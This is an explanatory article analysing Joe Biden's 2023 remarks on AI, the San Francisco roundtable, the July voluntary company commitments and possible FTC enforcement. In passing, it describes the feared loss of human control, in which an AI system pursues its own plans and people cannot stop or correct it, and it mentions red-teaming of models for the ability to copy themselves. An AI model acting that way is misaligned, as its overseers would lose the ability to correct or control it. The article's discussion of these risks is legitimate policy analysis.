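# Joe Biden's 2023 remarks on AI before the executive order

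## Background, and Biden's answer on whether AI is dangerous

Joe Biden, president of the United States from 2021 to 2025, spoke publicly about artificial intelligence on at least nine days between April and October 2023. He usually spoke briefly, either before a meeting with scientists, critics or company heads, or in a few sentences of a longer speech. The remarks began four months after the release of ChatGPT and ended on 30 October, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI.

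OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a million users within five days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023), and Google declared a "code red" in response. AI then moved "from the margins to a central priority" at the White House, CNN's Jeremy Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. People who had advised the administration told him they had worried it was giving AI too little attention. By June 2023, senior officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week.

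Biden saw ChatGPT demonstrated in the Oval Office in early April. An aide asked it to summarize *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and to turn the ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. The request continued a joke from weeks earlier, when Biden told Springsteen, who is from New Jersey, that the case gave Delaware a claim to him too. ChatGPT produced the lyrics immediately, and by Diamond's account the president "was wowed". The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and before it ended Biden reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority.

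The administration already had some policy to build on. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. National Law Review's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Blueprint* describes five non-binding principles, beginning with protection from unsafe or ineffective systems and from discriminatory algorithms. On 16 February 2023, Biden signed an executive order on racial equity that included a few lines about AI. The White House's text of the order requires federal agencies that design, buy or use AI to do so "in a manner that advances equity". It defines algorithmic discrimination as automated systems contributing to unjustified different treatment of people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait, but requires agencies only to "consider opportunities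 to" prevent and remedy it. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) later described the order as directing agencies to protect the public from such algorithms, which is more than the text requires.

His main remarks on AI in 2023 were:

- 4 April: to his science advisers, at the White House
- 4 May: to the heads of four AI companies, at the White House
- 1 June: to graduates of the Air Force Academy, in Colorado
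- 8 June: with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the White House
- 20 June: to AI experts and critics, in San Francisco
- 21 July: on the voluntary commitments of seven companies, at the White House
- 19 September: to the United Nations General Assembly, in New York
- 27 September: to his science advisers again, in San Francisco
- 30 October: at the signing of the executive order

### The exchange of 4 April

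The advisers were the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts in science, engineering, technology and medicine. Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, co-chaired it with Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology and Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They met Biden in the State Dining Room at about 3 p.m. Reporters heard only his opening remarks. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reported that the discussion was private.

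Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, began by joking that the reporters were so calm because they thought the artificial intelligence was watching them. He then said the meeting would address the opportunities and risks of AI. It could help with "very difficult challenges like disease and climate change", he said, but it also posed potential risks to society, the economy and national security. He mentioned privacy, bias and disinformation, and said technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before making them public. Before starting the meeting, he drew a comparison with social media and asked Congress for privacy legislation.

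A reporter asked Biden twice whether he thought AI was dangerous. Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." The next question was about the indictment of Donald Trump, and the public part of the meeting ended there.

Biden's best-known line of the day was an unprepared answer to a yes-or-no question, given before his advisers had briefed him. The news coverage soon obscured this. Within the hour, Zeke Miller of the Associated Press had published *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe* (Miller, 2023), which led with the meeting and left the reply until the very end. By the next morning, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (Miller, 2023) opened with Biden saying it "remains to be seen" whether AI is dangerous. Its first sentence left out "It could be", so anyone who read only that sentence would have thought Biden was less worried than he had sounded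 in the room.

The earlier story also misquotes Biden slightly. It has him saying of AI that "it also has to address the potential risks", as though this were the technology's job. The official transcript has "we also have to address". In his prepared remarks, Biden treated the risks as something for people to deal with now, whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous.

### Later versions of the answer

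A month later Biden stated the danger outright. On 4 May he briefly joined a meeting that Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials held with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he told them, in a video on his Twitter account quoted in SecurityWeek's *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks*. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* gives a fuller quotation, in which he added "I know you understand that" and asked the executives to educate the government about what would best protect society.

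This is about the strongest thing he himself said on the subject all year, and also one of the vaguest, since he did not say what the danger was. The official White House readout (2023) omits the sentence and instead lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, some of them "current" and some "potential". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), published the same day, is even more specific and names cybersecurity and biosecurity among the national security concerns. His staff therefore had a fairly detailed picture of the dangers while he spoke of them only in general terms.

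On 1 June he became more specific, though he was relaying what others had told him. In *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*, Biden (2023) first gave his own view that technologies such as AI and 3D printing "could change the character of conflict itself". He then recalled an Oval Office meeting with "12 leading" AI scientists, corrected the number to eight, and said that some of them were very worried that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". He himself commented only that there was "a lot to deal with", along with an incredible opportunity.

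Nobody seems to have established which meeting this was. The PCAST session took place in the State Dining Room. The ChatGPT demonstration did take place in the Oval Office, but the people Diamond placed there were presidential aides. The Washington Examiner (2023), which reported the speech, did not identify the scientists either. The attendance figures Biden gave do little to identify the meeting. A week later he spoke of having convened about 13 leaders in AI, and in September of "10, 12" major figures. He may have had several meetings in mind, or remembered one imprecisely. The remark is good evidence of which fear had stayed with him, but not of who had voiced it.

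Shortly before the speech, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, about a new statement in which experts warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Kirby answered that the council took it very seriously, according to the Washington Examiner. The only "existential threat" Biden named in his speech at the academy was climate change.

Biden said the most about AI on 8 June, when he met Sunak. That morning, in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) called the changes in the world economy the greatest since the Industrial Revolution and said he expected AI to play a big part in them. At the news conference that afternoon, a reporter asked Sunak about AI and existential threats, and Sunak answered. Biden raised the subject himself a little later, while answering a BBC question about a trade agreement.

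Biden's answer in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (Biden, 2023) mixes his own opinions with other people's. Speaking for himself, he said that AI might cure cancer and that it "has the potential to do great damage if it's not controlled". He also said he knew of no technological change in human history as fundamental as the one AI might bring. "It is staggering," he said, twice. In context, that line describes the size of the change, good or bad, though journalists have quoted it as an expression of alarm. He attributed the more frightening ideas to the industry, saying that the "very architects" of AI were concerned about it "getting out of hand" and that some of them wondered whether a machine would begin to think for itself without anyone programming it. He added that this sounded like science fiction, and then that some of it was close to science fiction.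 It is hard to tell from the transcript whether he meant that the fear was far-fetched or that it was becoming realistic.

When he announced the companies' commitments on 21 July, Biden again described the danger as possible rather than certain. He asked for vigilance about threats that new technologies "can pose — don't have to, but can pose" to democracy and American values. This repeated his April answer, but emphasized what people can still choose rather than what they don't know.

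In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, Biden (2023) repeated a version of his May line, telling delegates that AI held "both enormous potential and enormous peril". He said governments had to see that it served as a tool of opportunity and not as a weapon of oppression, and he wanted to "make sure we govern this technology, not the other way around". The words "not the other way around" could be a warning about machines that rule people or just a turn of phrase, and he gave no sign of which he intended. In the same speech he again used the word "existential" only for the climate.

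Eight days later, Biden met with PCAST again. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) spoke of the "profound risk if we don't do it well" and said that "we can't kid ourselves" about it. He also acknowledged "vast differences" among the leading AI developers he had met over the technology's potential and dangers, which bears directly on his April reply.

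At the signing on 30 October, Biden finally described some of AI's harms as current. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said that AI was making life worse in some cases and that people were using it to deceive others: "it's already happening".

### What "dangerous" could mean

Biden's wording went from "could be" in April to "enormous danger" in May, back to "can pose" in July, and on to "already happening" in October. These statements seem inconsistent mostly because he was talking about different dangers.

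One danger is misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm. Another is accident, in which the system fails in a way nobody wanted. AI can also cause social harm without an attacker or a fault, because people can lose their jobs, their privacy or fair treatment when it is widely used. Some researchers also fear a loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues its own plans and people can no longer stop or correct it. The reporter's question in April covered all of these dangers together, as did Biden's answer.

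People were already misusing AI. Faked pictures of Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump under arrest were circulating online, and Miller's first report of the PCAST meeting linked to a story about them. In October Biden described how a fraudster needs only three seconds of someone's recorded voice to imitate it and ask the family for money. He said he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" These anecdotes show that the harm existed, but not how common such fraud was. Biden still spoke of graver misuse as a possibility. He said AI "can make it easier" for hackers to exploit weaknesses in software, and he ordered work to make sure that AI did not add to chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

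Social harm from AI was also documented, partly in Biden's own orders. The February order told agencies to look for ways to "prevent and remedy" algorithmic discrimination, which implies that some had already occurred. The White House noted in its fact sheet that four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, had jointly promised in late April to use their existing powers against AI-related harms. Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy days before the PCAST meeting. The effects on employment were much less clear. Biden said in July that AI had the power to disrupt jobs and industries, but in October he was still asking for a report on its possible effects on the labor market.

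Biden's "it remains to be seen" was a fair account of what the government knew about AI accidents. Chatbots were giving biased and false answers in the spring of 2023, and because some companies kept their training data secret, outsiders had trouble finding out why, SecurityWeek reported. A wrong line in a song about the Delaware River hurts nobody, but the same sort of error in a medical or military system might. The administration responded in May by getting seven AI developers to open their models to thousands of outside testers at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas that August. Officials who arrange such a test expect to find faults but do not yet know which ones. Heather Frase of Georgetown University thought the event was a novel way to look for risks, though probably less thorough than a long audit.

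Biden never said in these remarks whether he himself thought humans could lose control of AI. He attributed that fear to "some" scientists at the Air Force Academy, and to industry leaders when he appeared with Sunak. He came closest to giving his own view with the phrase "great damage if it's not controlled", but "controlled" there probably means "regulated". Just before it he was talking about a group of nations working out a common proposal, and just after it about watermarks on AI-made material.

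### Was the April answer right?

There is a good case for Biden's answer. ChatGPT was four months old. Biden was about to hear from his own scientific council, and a firm yes or no would have told its members the conclusion before they had spoken. Specialists disagreed, as he found over the following months. A plain yes would also have been uninformative, because it would have grouped voice fraud, biased hiring software and runaway machines together as if the evidence for each were equally strong. Biden did not treat his doubt as a reason to do nothing, since he had just told the companies to make their products safe before release. That demand makes sense whether AI proves very dangerous or only slightly so. If anything, uncertainty is the best reason for testing. The second half of his reply, which the next morning's lead left out, kept open the possibility that AI is dangerous.

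Biden's answer can be criticized as too mild because his government already knew about the risks. OSTP had written the AI Bill of Rights before ChatGPT existed because officials thought automated systems could hurt people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked at OSTP, told Diamond that ChatGPT served "to democratize the fear", meaning that the public now shared concerns specialists had held for some time. In March 2023 prominent researchers had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. Soon after the PCAST meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google and spoke about the risks, as Smithsonian Magazine recounted. Biden's "it could be" conveyed little of these warnings from people who had built the technology, although the warnings did not prove that people would lose control of AI.

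This second case is stronger on the harms that were already visible. Biden could have added one sentence saying that AI was being used to deceive people and to treat some of them unfairly, and that nobody yet knew about the other dangers. He said much of this himself in October. His caution about loss of control is easier to defend, because there was no settled expert opinion for him to report.

The answer also fitted awkwardly with the speech he had just given. "It remains to be seen" suggests that the country should wait for evidence of danger, but a few minutes earlier he had put the burden on companies to make sure their products were safe before releasing them to the public. Under that rule an untested system is not presumed safe, so an answer closer to "yes, until they show us otherwise" would have been more consistent with his remarks.

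## The lesson of social media, and the San Francisco meeting

Biden justified his demand on the companies by pointing to social media. He made the comparison in April, June and July 2023, in nearly the same words each time. In July he said social media had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do without the right safeguards in place". In April he had also identified the harm as damage to young people's mental health. According to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), he believed the government had dealt with the risks of social media too late.

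Spelled out, Biden's argument is that social media did harm because it lacked safeguards, and that AI is a powerful technology of the same kind. He concludes that companies must make AI products safe before releasing them and that Congress must act. He usually made this argument in a few sentences, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

### Did social media do the harm?

In May 2023 the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people. He cited a study in which American adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. The researchers adjusted for the teenagers' mental health at the start, but could not rule out that something else in their lives explained both the heavy use and the symptoms. Murthy concluded only that nobody could yet call social media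 sufficiently safe for children.

In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin produced better evidence of cause by using the fact that Facebook had reached American colleges at different times. They found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. But those students used an early version of Facebook on computers, so the result may not apply to thirteen-year-olds with phones. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

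Researchers still disagree. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media had caused a wave of mental illness among the young. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that the data mostly showed correlation. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers paid some American adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. They felt slightly better than people who stayed on, by about 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The small average could still hide serious harm to a few people, and it is weak evidence about children. Biden stated as fact a harm that is likely for some young people but unproven for young people in general.

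It is harder still to show that missing safeguards were the cause. In 1998, Congress restricted the collection of data from children under 13, and many platforms responded by barring those children, who often signed up anyway. Nobody knows how much harm stricter rules would have prevented.

### Where the comparison fits AI, and where it does not

The comparison with social media fits best in how companies release products. Social media firms gave their services to millions of people and dealt with the faults afterwards, and AI developers, some of them the same firms, were doing much the same in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* pointed out that technology companies already used AI to recommend videos, so some of what people blamed on social media was already a problem with AI.

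The comparison between AI and social media also fits false information. Tristan Harris, a critic of social media who met Biden in June, said that AI would "supercharge" it. In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), he cited a fake video in which Biden announced a military draft and a fake photograph of the Pentagon after a bombing.

Weapons pose a different risk from social media, because one capable user could do harm with a model that taught them to make a dangerous pathogen. A developer that had published the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, could not take them back. Any harm from social media builds gradually, through years of use by very many people, and a government that acts late can still order changes.

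The comparison with social media also fits poorly for AI systems that act by themselves, because a social media feed only recommends things and leaves a person to act on them. Specialists disagreed about how much to worry. At a forum recorded in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, another of the June guests, rejected the idea of an AI with its own will but allowed that such a powerful tool "may be difficult to control". When a radio interviewer asked Harris for a useful precedent, he chose nuclear weapons over social media. He said that people had worked hard to limit the number of nuclear states to nine, and that AI needed the same sort of international agreement.

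### Safe before release

Biden used social media to argue for safety before release. His demand was reasonable, but social media was not the best reason for it, because testing before release would probably have caught little of what worried him about social media. An app's effect on a generation's mood can appear only once that generation has used it. Social media is a better argument for monitoring products after release, with data for outside researchers and a regulator able to order changes. Testing before release makes more sense for dangers that social media hardly posed. For example, a developer can check whether a model gives weapons instructions before the public can use it.

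He also never defined "safe". In May, according to the White House readout, he told company heads to make their products safe and secure before deploying them or making them public. By June he described this as a responsibility to make sure products "are used safely before making them public", which, taken literally, no company can do. A general chatbot has no particular use to judge it by, unlike a medicine, whose risks a regulator can weigh against its benefits for a particular illness. Someone therefore has to decide which of the chatbot's failures count and how many are acceptable.

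The duty was also moral rather than legal, because no federal law required developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Harris thought that was the weak point. He told his interviewer that talk of ethics and responsibility "will get bulldozed by the incentives" to release products quickly, and suggested making companies liable for the harm their models cause. The White House first sought voluntary promises, which the companies made in July.

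### The law he asked for

In his June *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) described the harm done by social media and then immediately asked Congress for a bipartisan privacy law. The law would strictly limit the collection of personal data, ban targeted advertising to children, and "require companies to put health and safety first".

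The law Biden asked for was meant for social media, but it might also have affected AI, since limits on personal data could restrict what developers train their models on, and a broad enough duty to protect health could cover chatbots. He did not ask for tests of AI models or for an agency to run them, so even if Congress had passed everything he requested that day, a company could still have released a powerful model without checking whether it helped people build weapons.

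Congress did not pass it. A broad privacy bill had failed in 2022 after a House committee approved it 53 to 2, and another stalled in 2024. Congress came closest in July 2024, when the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have banned targeted advertising to children and teenagers and required platforms to take reasonable care to protect them. The House never voted on it. Congress had not passed a general privacy law by the end of 2025 and seems not to have passed one since.

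### The meeting at the Fairmont

On 20 June Biden met eight guests at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. He had seen the heads of four AI companies in May, and Diamond reported that Biden now wanted a view from outside the industry. The companies were lobbying in Washington and proposing rules for themselves, De Vynck and Lima noted in *Biden meets with tech company critics on AI*, and critics suspected them of trying to shape those rules for their own benefit. A White House official told MeriTalk that the guests included people outspoken about AI's effects on jobs, children and bias, and others who understood its benefits for education and medicine.

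The guest list appears in the press pool's record of the day, Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*:

- Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and became known for attacking social media companies
- Jim Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and the media
- Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who works on the ethics of technology
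- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, known for research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence
- Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-director of its institute for human-centered AI
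- Sal Khan, founder of the free online teaching service Khan Academy

Several of them still had ties to the industry. Khan got access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, according to Fortune (2023), and released a tutor built on it in March 2023. Li had led AI work at Google Cloud and was a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, an AI investor. Etzioni helped start AI companies. Unlike the May guests, none of them ran a company building the largest models.

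Biden spoke for four minutes. He said AI already helped people search the internet and avoid traffic, listed what his administration had done, and repeated the social media comparison. Then he said, "I have a lot to learn", and asked the press to leave. The questions reporters shouted on the way out were about his son's guilty plea. His motorcade left the hotel 93 minutes after the press did, so the private discussion may have lasted over an hour. Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden told the guests to take as long as they needed.

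### What the guests remembered

There is no public transcript of the discussion, and most of what is known comes from the guests, who tended to recall the subjects they worked on. Harris said he had concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy". Steyer told the Los Angeles Times he had warned Biden that young people could be the big winners or losers from AI, and that it might worsen their mental health problems. In these accounts, Steyer's warning was the closest to Biden's own argument from social media.

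Buolamwini recalled in Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism* that the conversation began with how AI was affecting real people. She discussed Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. The excitement at the meeting about AI in education made her uneasy, because the companies behind the models would not disclose their training data and workers had labeled toxic material for a dollar or two an hour. She did not say who was excited, though Khan was at the meeting.

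Li and Reich wrote in Stanford HAI (2023) that they told Biden this was "America's moonshot moment for AI" and asked for public investment on the scale of NASA's. They wrote that industry had produced 32 significant AI systems in 2022 and universities only three, largely because academics could not afford the computing power. On GeekWire's *Shift AI Podcast*, Etzioni also recalled discussion of moonshots, as well as election misinformation. He found the president witty and especially keen on using AI against cancer.

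The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) quotes a San Francisco Chronicle headline in which the guests asked for a "moonshot moment" to regulate AI. Li and Reich mainly wanted the government to spend money, and they warned against stifling innovation. Steyer also used the word "moonshot" when he argued that a few large companies should not decide AI's future. The guests evidently agreed more on the metaphor than on the policy. Harris said the meeting had not focused on specific regulatory proposals, and none of these accounts mentions a discussion of losing control of AI.

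### The fundraisers

The trip was partly for Biden's reelection campaign, with two fundraisers on 19 June and two more on the day of the meeting. The first was at the home of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and his wife, Shannon Hunt-Scott. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board, co-hosted it. About 40 people attended, according to *Pool Reports of June 19, 2023* (Earle and Gangitano, 2023).

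People with a large financial interest in AI were therefore raising money for Biden the day before he met the industry's critics. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but not evidence that they changed his policy. The quotations reporters passed on from the speech do not mention AI, and neither does the official subject index to *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Los Gatos, California*, by Biden (2023). The reporters left after the speech, so these records do not show what he discussed with the donors privately. Microsoft had little need of a fundraiser to reach him, since its chief executive had been at the White House in May.

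The critics also had connections to the White House. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led Biden's AI policy, had advised Steyer's organization, Common Sense Media, from 2015 to 2020 and helped negotiate California's 2018 privacy law. He returned to the organization in 2025, as its *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) announced.

### Did the meeting change policy?

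It is hard to trace any later policy to the Fairmont meeting. Diamond reported that day that companies would probably announce commitments in July and that officials were already preparing executive orders. Biden had brought up watermarks for AI-made material twelve days earlier, while appearing with Sunak. Buolamwini wanted the White House budget office to make the AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies, but the office's guidance on agencies' use of AI was already overdue.

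Research computing is the most likely exception. ITPro Today reported that Li asked Biden to fund a national store of computing power and data for researchers, and the October executive order directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot version. But Li had served on the government task force that planned it in 2021 and 2022, according to her biographical note in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting*. The idea had reached the White House long before she met the president, so at most she may have helped move it up his list of priorities.

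## The July commitments: what Biden said and what the companies signed

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. He spoke in the Roosevelt Room for about six minutes, calling the commitments "real" and "concrete" and saying the companies would implement them "immediately". The White House published the text of the commitments the same day, and several are narrower than he made them sound.

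Each company sent one executive, listed in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

- Amazon: Adam Selipsky, chief executive of Amazon Web Services
- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, chief executive
- Google: Kent Walker, president of global affairs
- Inflection AI, a California startup: Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive and co-founder
- Meta: Nick Clegg, president of global affairs
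- Microsoft: Brad Smith, vice chair and president
- OpenAI: Greg Brockman, president and co-founder

Biden came in saying "I'm the AI" and, according to the transcript, followed it with a quip about Abe Lincoln. But the pool reporter thought Biden had told people to blame his mistakes on the AI (Smith, 2023, *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*).

Biden answered no questions, including one that Kelly O'Donnell of NBC News asked about China's hacking of cabinet officials as he left. Her question was related to the day's subject. Microsoft had spent the previous week dealing with a Chinese hack of American officials' email, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The hackers had apparently obtained one of the company's most closely guarded keys. Microsoft's Brad Smith was in the room to promise,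 among other things, that the company would protect its AI models from theft.

Biden also said that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months earlier and that "most of them are here again". But of the four chief executives on the White House list for the May meeting, only Amodei returned in July. The remark is closer to the truth for companies, since all four from May sent someone in July, but Amazon, Inflection and Meta were new. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) repeated the mistake, reporting that he had met "many of the executives" in May.

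### The eight commitments

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. For safety, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm, partly with outside experts
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments

For security, they promised to:

3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff
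4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses

For trust, they promised to:

5. develop ways for people to tell when AI has made a sound, picture or video
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on the risks
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

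A red-teamer plays the attacker. For example, a biologist might pose as someone trying to make a pathogen and record how much useful help the model gives. The companies agreed to pay special attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself. Self-copying is one part of the fear of losing control of AI, a fear Biden had so far only attributed to other people. He did not mention self-copying in his speech, but his administration had got the companies to test for it. The text sets no common tests, as the law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), so each company could choose its own.

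Because anyone who has a model's weights can run it, the companies promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to staff who needed it, and watch for insider theft. They did not promise to keep the weights secret permanently. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that Meta had let the public download some of its most advanced models, that most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so, and that the companies had not agreed on a rule for deciding when to release weights.

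Provenance data is information attached to a picture, video or recording that shows where it came from, including whether AI made it. A watermark is a signal inside the content itself. A screenshot can remove provenance data. A watermark may survive a screenshot, but it also has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. The companies could use either or both. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user.

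### How the speech differs from the text

In the published text, the companies "are making" the commitments immediately. Biden said they would *implement* them immediately, which is a bigger claim. The NPR broadcast in Connecticut Public's *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (2023) made the same claim, that the agreements would "go into effect immediately".

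Biden's claim that the companies would implement the commitments immediately was wrong for most of them, because of a clause on scope. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises to test models, protect their weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated content and publish reports all mention particular models, so they required nothing for products already in use. The companies could start immediately on the promises to share information, do research and help solve society's greatest problems, though these are also the vaguest.

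The text does not explain how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each release. If it means July 2023, the promises would cover more and more models as the technology improved, but if it means the release date, they would not cover a model that only matched its best competitor.

Biden told the companies they had an obligation to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it, which he said meant testing it. But Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies never said how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release. Bloomberg Government reported that the companies also didn't need an outside group's approval and only had to report risks such as bias, not eliminate them. A company could therefore find a serious fault, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its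 commitments.

He also said that companies would make the results of their assessments public, and the introduction to the White House text has nearly the same words. In the commitment itself, the companies agree to publish safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one. But each company decides what is responsible, and none promised to show the withheld findings to the government.

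Biden spoke of "labeling content that has been altered or AI-generated", and the fact sheet, copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also uses the general word "content". The commitment the companies signed covers only audio and visual content, so an AI-written news article or fraudulent email needs no label. Ee and O'Brien acknowledged technical obstacles to watermarking text but could not tell whether these were why text was left out. The commitment also exempts material that is easy to tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its marking method, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

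Biden added that the companies would "invest in education and new jobs". They had agreed to support the education and training of students and workers, but the text of their commitments does not include a promise to invest in jobs.

### Two imaginary releases

Suppose that in August 2023 one of the seven companies releases a chatbot weaker than GPT-4 and a model that only writes text but is more powerful than anything on the market.

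| Commitment | Weaker chatbot | Stronger text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Not required | Required, if this is a major release |
| Sharing information on risks | General duty of the company | General duty of the company |
| Protecting weights | Not required | Required while the weights are unreleased |
| Rewards for finding faults | Not required | Required |
| Marking AI-made content | Not required | Not required, because it produces only text |
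| Public report | Not required | Required, except for findings too dangerous to publish |
| Research on social harms | General duty of the company | General duty of the company |
| Work on society's problems | General duty of the company | General duty of the company |

The company has no obligations specific to the weaker chatbot, even if a hundred million people use it, so it could skip outside testing and publish no report. It must do much more for the stronger model, but can still let users pass off the output as human writing.

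This division makes sense for weapons. If existing chatbots gave little help with a pathogen, the danger would come from better ones, and testing those first is a sensible use of experts' time. It makes much less sense for discrimination and deception, which did not require a model better than GPT-4. The evidence in 2023 was clearest for these harms, but the promises about particular models did not cover the products already causing them.

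### What "voluntary" meant

The agreement set no penalty for companies that broke their promises, and the White House appointed nobody to check compliance. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no benchmarks for judging success, and officials could not give a timeline for companies' reports or outside checks. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported no exact plan for doing so.

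The White House also admitted to Axios that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, called this "a bad place to be in".

The promises had no end date. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect, but they had signed no contract that the government could enforce in court.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce them?

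The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was another possible route. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2016) explained that a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. In an earlier policy statement, the FTC (1983) listed "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it had found misleading or deceptive.

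Four days after Biden's speech, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could use this power against a company that broke its July promises. The FTC had already acted against companies that falsely said they followed a voluntary agreement on transferring Europeans' data. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also written about the AI commitments on their websites, which makes it easier to treat the promises as statements to customers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, saying that a broken promise "could expose" a company to FTC action.

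The argument is sound for the definite promises. If the maker of the stronger imaginary model told customers that outside experts had tested it when nobody had, the FTC would have a good case. Its case would be weak for a promise to "prioritize" research, because almost any research budget could satisfy that. It also couldn't do anything about the weaker chatbot, because the company had promised nothing specific about it. Kelley Drye noted that the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary person, not only its fine print. An ordinary person who watched the speech might well have thought that every new AI product would be tested. But that impression came mainly from Biden, and the FTC would have to show that the company itself had misled people.

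Even a successful case might cost a company little. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. In a case Kelley Drye cited, Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating an earlier order.

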